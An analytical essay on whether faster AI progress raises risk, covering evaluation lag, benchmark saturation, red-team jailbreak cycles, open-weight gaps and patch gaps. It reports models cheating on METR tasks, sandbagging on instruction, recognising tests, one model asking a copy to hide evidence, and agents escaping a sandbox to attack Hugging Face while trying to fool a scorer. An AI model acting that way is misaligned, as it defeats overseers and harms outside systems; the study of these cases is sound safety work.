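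Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, shows how a shortage of time can affect which safety work researchers choose. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on December 3, moved the team from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of that kind, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

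This is evidence that some safety research can produce useful tools quickly. It also suggests that fast progress may favour quick methods over deeper understanding, though the team had reason to change course even without a deadline. Giving up that understanding would do more harm if later models turned out to require it. In terms of Gan's models, the team would be gaining safety knowledge faster now at the risk that less of it stays useful.

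Other work needs calendar time, however much computing power or talent a developer has. Running a thousand copies of a model reveals a rare fault sooner, much as a larger vaccine trial reveals a rare side effect, but it doesn't show how an agent behaves after six months with the same users or whether staff gradually stop checking its work. Anthropic makes a similar point about society in an essay on AI that builds its own successors. Even such AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. So even if AI sped up capability and safety research equally, a developer that reached a given level of capability in one year instead of five would have a fifth as long for the work that needs calendar time.

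### Why a capability trend is not a risk trend

A rising capability curve doesn't show how much more dangerous models have become. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Time horizons had by then been growing quickly for years. Low risk at that point could mean that safeguards had kept up or that the models weren't yet capable enough for weak safeguards to matter, and the capability curve would look the same in both cases.

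The trends help to estimate $v$, the speed of progress in the earlier formula for cumulative hazard. They don't help to estimate $d(A)$, the danger at each capability level, or $b$, which determines whether doubling the speed makes the climb more or less dangerous. We therefore can't tell from a doubling time of 3.6 months whether speed adds risk.

There is no agreed index of safety progress to compare with capability progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much research AI performs, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these measures how much researchers have learned about making models safe. The division of computing power is a poor substitute, as Anthropic points out, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier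 model does. METR had also planned to check that division, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies survey their staff, and test AI separately on safety and capability research, to see whether both kinds of work are speeding up equally. They found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. Their proposals would show whether safety research was getting faster, but not whether it was reducing the danger, since a team could run twice as many experiments and still not know whether its model was hiding something.

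## Whether evaluations keep up with releases

Evaluation lag is the time between when a model is built or put into use and when it has been adequately tested for what it can do and what it tends to do. The longer the lag, the more the newest model differs from the last one that was properly assessed. More money or computing power can speed up some parts of testing, but other parts take time regardless of budget, and some questions stay open however long testers have.

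### The parts of evaluation lag

Testers have to design a test before they can run it. METR enlarged its time-horizon test from 170 tasks in March 2025 to 228 in January 2026, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. All the added tasks came from an existing collection and had since passed METR's quality checks. METR also dropped or changed dozens of older tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could earn points without doing the work. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, so AI can't yet take over test design.

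Testers can design an evaluation faster when they know what to look for. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether models attack systems that aren't part of their task. The test gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier targets in the surrounding software. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, states that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had this test ready before it released Astra on September 3. But METR had assessed Sol in June, before anyone had thought of the test, so a longer assessment might not have revealed the problem.

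Many tests also need human baselines, which record how long people take on the same tasks or how well they do. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. Results also depend on the method used. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

More computing power doesn't speed up human baselines, because a person needs 40 hours to do a 40-hour task. Hiring more people lets testers time many tasks at once, but the whole set still takes at least as long as its longest task. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so a person works about 600 hours in the 110 days that time horizons now take to double. Once horizons pass 600 hours, timing one person on one task of that length will take longer than the next doubling. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, horizons will reach 600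 hours in about 16 months if the trend continues. If they doubled every 220 days instead, the threshold would be 1,200 hours, and they would reach it in a little over three years. The time a baseline takes depends on the level of capability, but faster progress makes it more likely that models will have moved on before the baseline is finished.

Computing power shortens the test runs more than any other part of an evaluation. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which should take about a day. In practice, the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people check any run in which the model may have cheated.

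Evaluators may also have to pause testing because the tests themselves are dangerous. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and set up real-time monitoring. It resumed most testing only around October 1. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

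Even a finished test may not have a clear meaning. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
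|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capability that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Reasoning from the trend works only while progress is steady, so it is least reliable after a sudden jump, when an accurate measurement would matter most.

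Interpreting evidence can take months when it depends on a company's private data. On November 5, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on July 15, 113 days earlier. The review found that those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but time horizons now double in about 110 days, so the finding came roughly one doubling late. More staff might have shortened the delay, but METR noted that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained unsure about it.

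Finally, the developer needs time to act on the results. METR first received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. If METR had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it or change its plans.

### How long tests stay informative

Evaluators can rule out a dangerous ability only if their test is hard enough for the model to fail. When a model passes almost everything, its score gives only a lower bound on what it can do.

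METR's test approached this limit within weeks of being enlarged on January 29, 2026. The added long tasks had made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering the upper end of its 95% range from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. On February 20, METR added the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. The upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate, so the gain in precision had disappeared in three weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the test was nearly saturated, meaning that it had few tasks left that the best models failed.

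Small decisions about analysis also matter more near the limit. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected those for earlier models less. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on harder tasks that let METR measure horizons of up to 27 hours. For the six months in between, METR had no reliable public measure of how far the strongest models had advanced past 16 hours.

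Other tests have also had short lives:

| Test | When it was informative | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best score about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6% on the revised version, September 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Best AI score under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 8 months |
| METR's enlarged task set | January 2026 | Unreliable above 16 hours, May 2026 | 3 months |

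The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark, which Epoch AI runs. The benchmark contained errors for most of its life. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that staff found issues with two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that a later audit found small but critical errors in 42% of the original FrontierMath problems. On June 12 Epoch AI released a corrected version, on which the best model scored 88% on Tier 4. The corrected test therefore left little room to measure further improvement when it appeared, and three months later models had solved almost all of it.

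The mistakes hardly changed the ranking of the models, but they made all of them look weaker than they were. In a test of dangerous abilities, errors like these would make models look safer than they are.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of puzzle environments. People could solve all of them when the test came out, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test still has room to measure progress, but scores depend heavily on its setup. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the two models' ranking is unclear without knowing how each would score on other setups.

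Companies' own safety tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, because recent models score too well for the tests to be useful. It also believes HealthBench, a medical test little more than a year old, is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. A model that resists nearly every attack in an old test has probably become harder to attack, but the test can no longer show whether the next model is better or worse.

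Faster progress shortens the useful life of a test, even if the test covers the same range of ability. A test that covers three doublings of the time horizon lasts about 11 months if horizons double every 110 days, and 19 months at the older pace of 196 days. If testers take a year to build each replacement and start when the current test comes into use, then at the faster pace they have no informative test for about a month before each replacement is ready. At the older pace, the replacement is ready seven months before they need it.

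Testers could avoid the gap by starting sooner, because they can write harder tasks without a stronger model. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asks why METR added so few tasks between 2025 and 2026, and calls for many more that take people 16 hours to five days. If the shortage is due to priorities or hiring, a larger budget might solve it without slowing AI development.

But preparing in advance requires forecasting how hard the next test has to be, and people who study the trend have guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. It was halfway there the next month. Other researchers used a test called Think Fast to measure how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon could pass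 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts that model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, and the model was close to saturating the test.

### How long outside testers get

Outside testers usually work to the developer's release schedule. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by miclchen, lists the access times that companies and testers have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research, with human spot checks. Many models are missing because nobody published how long testers had access, so the listed times may not be typical. The last row of the table draws on later reporting.

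| Model | Release | Outside access before release | Limits on the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days | METR tested an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR, about 3 weeks | OpenAI put the work at 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR, 4 weeks | Early results came 6 days before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | AISI, 7 days | AISI tested an early version |
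| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | AISI, 8 days | US testers had a one-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | AISI, 3 working days | Apollo Research gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days | SecureBio's tests covered biology |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 9, 2026 | AISI, none | Anthropic did not submit the model |

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the model's release. In September 2024, METR had only six days with o1-preview. It later had a week with GPT-4.5, four weeks with GPT-5 and, in November 2025, two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 was open to outside testers for the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for AI companies lists as appropriate for most serious risks. These records don't show that testing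 periods shorten steadily as progress speeds up, though most of the periods are short.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluation that reached no conclusion for lack of time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it would have needed new experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time". Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo might have reached a conclusion if the release had been a few months later. But slower progress would have helped only if Anthropic had given Apollo the extra time, and a company can do that at any pace of progress by postponing one release.

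Politics also affects evaluators' access to models. Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first model that Anthropic released without submitting it to AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test either company's next model. The likely reason is a request from the US government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and had dropped the request by October 11.

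Slower progress would not have prevented that dispute, but companies would probably have released fewer new models while it lasted. The model in Kelly's report was the second that Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month.

Tests before release also miss a model's earlier use inside the company. Miclchen's compilation has no dates of first internal use, so it can't show how long staff worked with each model before outsiders tested it. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He also suggested that published evaluations may not reflect how companies had been using the models, because staff often run them without the usual safeguards.

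A developer could close this gap without slowing its research much. OpenAI now requires GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them as coding agents. Models that pass go to a limited group before wider internal use. OpenAI also paused work that did not meet its new security rules until the work complied. The evaluation guards against poorly understood models only if it is informative.

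### When models recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests much less informative, and they more often exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore escape notice.

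Running more tests makes up for a model's ability to recognise tests only if it sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 1% of all other cases. If it can't recognise any tests, 300 of them have a 95% chance of revealing the misbehaviour. If it recognises nine in ten, 300 tests have only a 26% chance, and testers need about 3,000 to reach 95%. Developers can run ten times as many tests if they have more computing power. But if every test shares a feature that lets the model recognise it, no number of them will reveal the misbehaviour, and developers need a different kind of test.

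The GPT-6 Astra system card shows how hard evaluation results can be to interpret. Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, including some the company built after training had finished. It also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of work inside OpenAI. But OpenAI warns readers to consider these improvements alongside signs that the model detects when it is being evaluated. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded, which shows that it can hide its abilities but not that it does so without instructions.

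METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less often, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. In one incident that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks outsiders can't settle the question with a standard test before release, however long it lasts, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

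All this supports the level-only view. If OpenAI had taken five years instead of one to build a model as capable as Astra, the model would presumably recognise tests just as well. A person would still need 40 hours to complete a 40-hour task, and open-ended research would still be harder to score than code. If the model behaved well throughout because it recognised the test, a month of testing would produce no more useful evidence than a week. On this view, models are hard to evaluate because of how capable they are, and testers need better methods and access more than a slower schedule.

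The argument is persuasive about testing a single finished model, but less so about testing a series of increasingly capable models. If progress is slower, researchers have more time with models that can't yet tell when they are being tested. They could use those models to check whether a new method, such as reading a model's internal activity, gives the right answer. They would then have some reason to trust the method when stronger models arrive that do recognise tests. How much this would help depends on whether researchers can find such a method and whether it still works on the stronger models.

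### Which failures more time would cure

The documented failures have different causes, and only some would go away if developers reached the same capabilities more slowly. The table is based on the assumption that developers would give testers some of the extra time.

| Failure | Would slower progress help? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | It needed time to build new experiments |
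| Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath shortly before models saturated it | Yes | The corrected version would have stayed useful for longer |
| METR estimated most human times for long tasks | Partly | More time or more paid testers would help |
| METR could not settle on a time horizon for Sol | Hardly | Cheating made the results ambiguous |
| AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Hardly | It did not receive the model |
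| Astra could hide its abilities when told to | Only through research | A longer test of the same kind would not reveal them |

The evaluation failures that slower progress would fix are mostly those in which testers knew what to do next but ran out of time. Several of these could also be fixed by less drastic measures, such as giving testers earlier access, adding staff or delaying a single release. Slower progress would hardly affect the most worrying failures, because a model that hides what it can do may pass every test it is given.

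This suggests that a slowdown without better tests would leave a large part of the problem in place, but not that speed adds little risk. Faster progress brings developers sooner to models that existing tests can't assess, giving researchers less time to develop alternatives. In the earlier model with a single assessment team, some of the waiting steps need a longer assessment and others need a kind that doesn't exist yet. Speed adds to the queue in both cases, but more teams would help only with the steps that existing kinds of assessment can handle.

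AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says recent progress has already outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing models, especially because some risks now emerge during development. AISI has three years' experience of testing frontier models, but it also has an interest in showing that more testing is needed.

Governments face a longer delay, because they often want evidence from many tests or from real use. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose people to serious harm. Their review also has difficulty keeping up, since its second edition appeared in February 2026, 13 months after the first, and time horizons now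 grow about tenfold in a year.

Slower progress would ease the dilemma where the missing evidence comes from studies that take months, because more of those studies would finish before the models they describe were out of date. It would help less with rare harms, which may not appear until very many people use a model.

Developers can still protect people when a test is late or inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. If developers always did this and the safeguards worked, evaluation lag would inconvenience users somewhat but add much less danger. The lag adds the most danger when a company treats an unfinished test as evidence that its model is safe.

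## How quickly red teams and defenders find and fix weaknesses

Finding a weakness makes people safer only once someone fixes it. Developers have to repair the safeguards against misuse of their models, while software makers, hospitals and power companies have to repair the systems that a model could help someone attack. Faster AI progress leaves less time for these repairs before the next model arrives. How much risk this adds depends on how long the repairs take and whether they still work once that model is out.

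### The red-team cycle

Red teams are testers who attack a model's safeguards as a malicious user would. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which reliably make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests. When they find one, they report it, the developer repairs the safeguards, and the red team tries again. Turnaround is the time one full cycle takes.

A new model can force red teams and defenders to start over, because old repairs may not work on it. Suppose a developer releases five models, withdraws each one when the next arrives, and needs three one-month cycles of finding and fixing weaknesses to protect a model well. If no repairs carry over and a model comes out every six months, the current model is well protected half the time. If a model comes out every two months, none is well protected until three months after the fifth release.

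The slow developer still has more poorly protected months in total, 15 versus 11, because the fast one replaces its first four models before it has finished repairing them. So having to start repairs again with each new model doesn't by itself make faster progress more dangerous. If all repairs carry over, each developer has only three poorly protected months, but the fast developer spends the third of these months with its second, more capable model. If old models stay in use while one team works through the repairs, repairs pile up for the fast developer, as assessments did.

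The best public measurements of attack times come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two leading systems released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. Experts took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, using an attack that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

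Capability was rising quickly at the time. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months, which means growing at least 1.7-fold every six months. The effort needed to defeat safeguards and the length of tasks can't be measured on the same scale, but the comparison shows that safeguards can improve a great deal during rapid progress.

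Even so, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the two attacks worked about equally well once its experts had found them. Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red team, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to defeat on biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Systems from different companies took from half an hour to five hours to defeat.

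Attackers are improving too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do more of the search for jailbreaks, the hours experts need to find one become a less useful measure of how well a system is protected.

Attack times are also only part of turnaround. Davies's team went through the full cycle of attack and repair with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its "constitutional classifiers", a safeguard that monitors conversations as they happen. Davies did not say how long either company spent on repairs, so it is impossible to tell from the AISI figures whether turnaround has become shorter or longer.

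According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 (the numbers that make up the model) for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, so it doesn't measure how long any repair took.

### Whether safeguards carry over to the next model

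Greater capability alone doesn't make new models much harder to attack. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into protecting the model. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its developer keeps using an older, weaker model to monitor it.

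Defensive methods probably carry over to new models better than individual repairs do. AISI credits the progress to new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of jailbreaks, all of which a developer can use again on its next model. But AISI did not name the two systems it compared or say whether the same company built them, so the fortyfold increase doesn't show that repairs to one model protected its successor.

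If protection depends on effort, a developer could keep up with faster progress by spending more on safeguards. This favours the subtler level-only view that danger comes from the gap between capability and safeguards. Speed would then add risk mainly when spending on safeguards doesn't rise with it, or when more spending can't quickly stop new attacks.

Developers can't repair open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after releasing them. Users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests and switch off any monitoring. One alternative to these safeguards is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training by users might undo it.

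### The adaptation buffer

Since some widely available models will have weak safeguards, people also need to prepare for what those models can do. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer", which runs from a dangerous capability's first appearance in the most advanced models until it is widely available. The buffer eventually ends because reaching any fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time. According to Toner, a task that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good home computer a couple of years later.

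Defenders could use the buffer to prepare power companies for new kinds of attack, build security tools with the best available models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of dangerous capabilities, and that researchers could lengthen it by forecasting those capabilities earlier, so that preparation can start sooner. Earlier forecasts would help at any speed of progress.

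If other developers trail the leaders by a fixed amount of capability, doubling the speed of progress halves the buffer. If they instead need a fixed time to copy the leaders, the buffer stays the same length, but the leading models advance twice as far during it.

Toner warns that the strategy may fail if progress is very fast, because society could face several new threats at once. Suppose each buffer lasts six months. If a new dangerous capability appears once a year, defenders never have to prepare for more than one at a time. If one appears every two months, they have to prepare for three at once with the same people and budgets.

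### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag overall, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

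In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models with a score of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

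Two earlier studies help show whether the gap is changing. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the gap in general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures it in hacking and compares the result with AISI's internal tests from 2025.

| What the study measured | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
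| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability (Edwards and Emberson) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Lee and Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figure for October 2025 comes from Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*. The general gap has stayed at three to four months despite rapid progress, which is some evidence that other developers trail by a fixed time. AISI's own figures suggest that the hacking gap has narrowed. Lee and Barry's later figure is larger, but they used a different method, so it doesn't show that the hacking gap has widened again.

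Time horizons grow about 3.5-fold over a gap of six and a half months at the recent pace, but would only have doubled at the 2019 to 2025 pace.

These gaps can also be longer than the time defenders actually had. Kimi's weights came out on November 4, when the model was 64 days behind, so defenders had about two months between the first public model at that level and one that anyone could download. The gap has since grown to 93 days only because no better open-weight model has come out. Similarly, GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, about five months after the closed models with similar hacking scores. On the other hand, Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That extra time helps defenders only if the companies share what they know.

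The size of the gap also varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, after Z.ai trained it specifically to find them. A developer can therefore catch up early on one dangerous skill while remaining months behind overall.

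The closed models may also have pulled further ahead since some of these tests. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

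### How long software fixes take to reach people

Publishing a security fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw. The patch gap is the time between publishing the fix and getting it to users. Attackers once needed scarce expertise to exploit this gap. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built working attacks on the flaws behind 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help, and behind 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows.

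Open-weight models can now use public security fixes to build working attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It produced attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest took 12 hours, and none took more than 48. Each cost about $1,000 in computing power, though the whole project cost more than $100,000.

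Firefox and Google Chrome both release updates every week, so an attack could be ready several days before the fix reaches users. But GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Chrome, though Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on computing power for the attempt. Their attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw in the October 27 release after Ament and colleagues reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.

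Even when a software maker sends out fixes every week, some users are slow to install them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix for this reason. CyberScoop reports that security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, named slow patching as a weakness that AI will be especially good at exploiting.

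None of this evidence measures how long hospitals or power companies take to install fixes. Mozilla's precaution suggests that the slowest users need several months, which could be most of a five-month buffer. A software maker that can ship an update in a week needs far less time. Slower AI progress would therefore mainly help users who install fixes slowly, and only if it also lengthened the buffer.

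Once a capable open-weight model is available, slower progress does little to close the patch gap. If an attack can be built two days after a fix is published, but the fix takes a week to reach users, they are exposed for about five days each time, even if AI never improves again. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Those measures would help at any pace of AI progress, though a slower pace would give companies longer to adopt them.

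### Giving defenders a head start

AI can also speed up repairs, and Firefox is the clearest case. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox security flaws in February 2026, more than people had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla then gained early access to Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

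Mozilla attributes the improvement to much more capable models and to its staff becoming better at directing them and filtering out false reports. Here, faster AI progress also made defence faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win "decisively", whereas the industry previously hoped only to make attacks too expensive for most people.

Later results make that less certain. GLM-5.3's successful attacks came five to six months after the April repairs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 undisclosed flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes. If each stronger model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, defenders need a new head start with every model, and faster progress leaves them less time with each one. Mozilla's optimism is more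 reasonable if the supply of serious flaws is running out.

Firefox also has a skilled security team and can update itself on most users' computers. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn argues that AI can find and repair flaws quickly across the industry, so the hard part is getting the repairs installed. Other defenders were already overloaded in October 2026, when a wave of critical flaws became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain, but thinks this looks like the system working, as more people and money go into repairs.

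Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak programme now give defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills. Both companies also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing it to everyone. A browser maker can ship two updates in two weeks, but every Firefox version that Ament and colleagues compromised came out after this early-access period had ended.

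Open release can help defenders too. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because criminal groups can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

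A company can give defenders a longer head start by keeping a model restricted for longer, whatever the pace of progress. But the head start ends when any developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions. The slowest organisations would benefit only if several competing developers delayed unrestricted release, or if developers without advanced models took longer to catch up.

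## What the 2026 incidents show about speed

In several incidents in 2026, AI models acted on other people's computer systems without permission, and the companies later published dates that show how long they took to notice and respond. This evidence is like a medical case report, which can explain how one patient's unusual illness developed and what the doctors did, but can't show how common the illness is or whether another treatment would have worked better. Whether speed added to the danger depends on whether the same model would have done the same thing if its developer had taken longer to build it, which is harder to establish.

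### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. Each AI agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The agents worked in sealed environments, without their usual safeguards. Some agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

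Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the hidden strings, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway to help the group.

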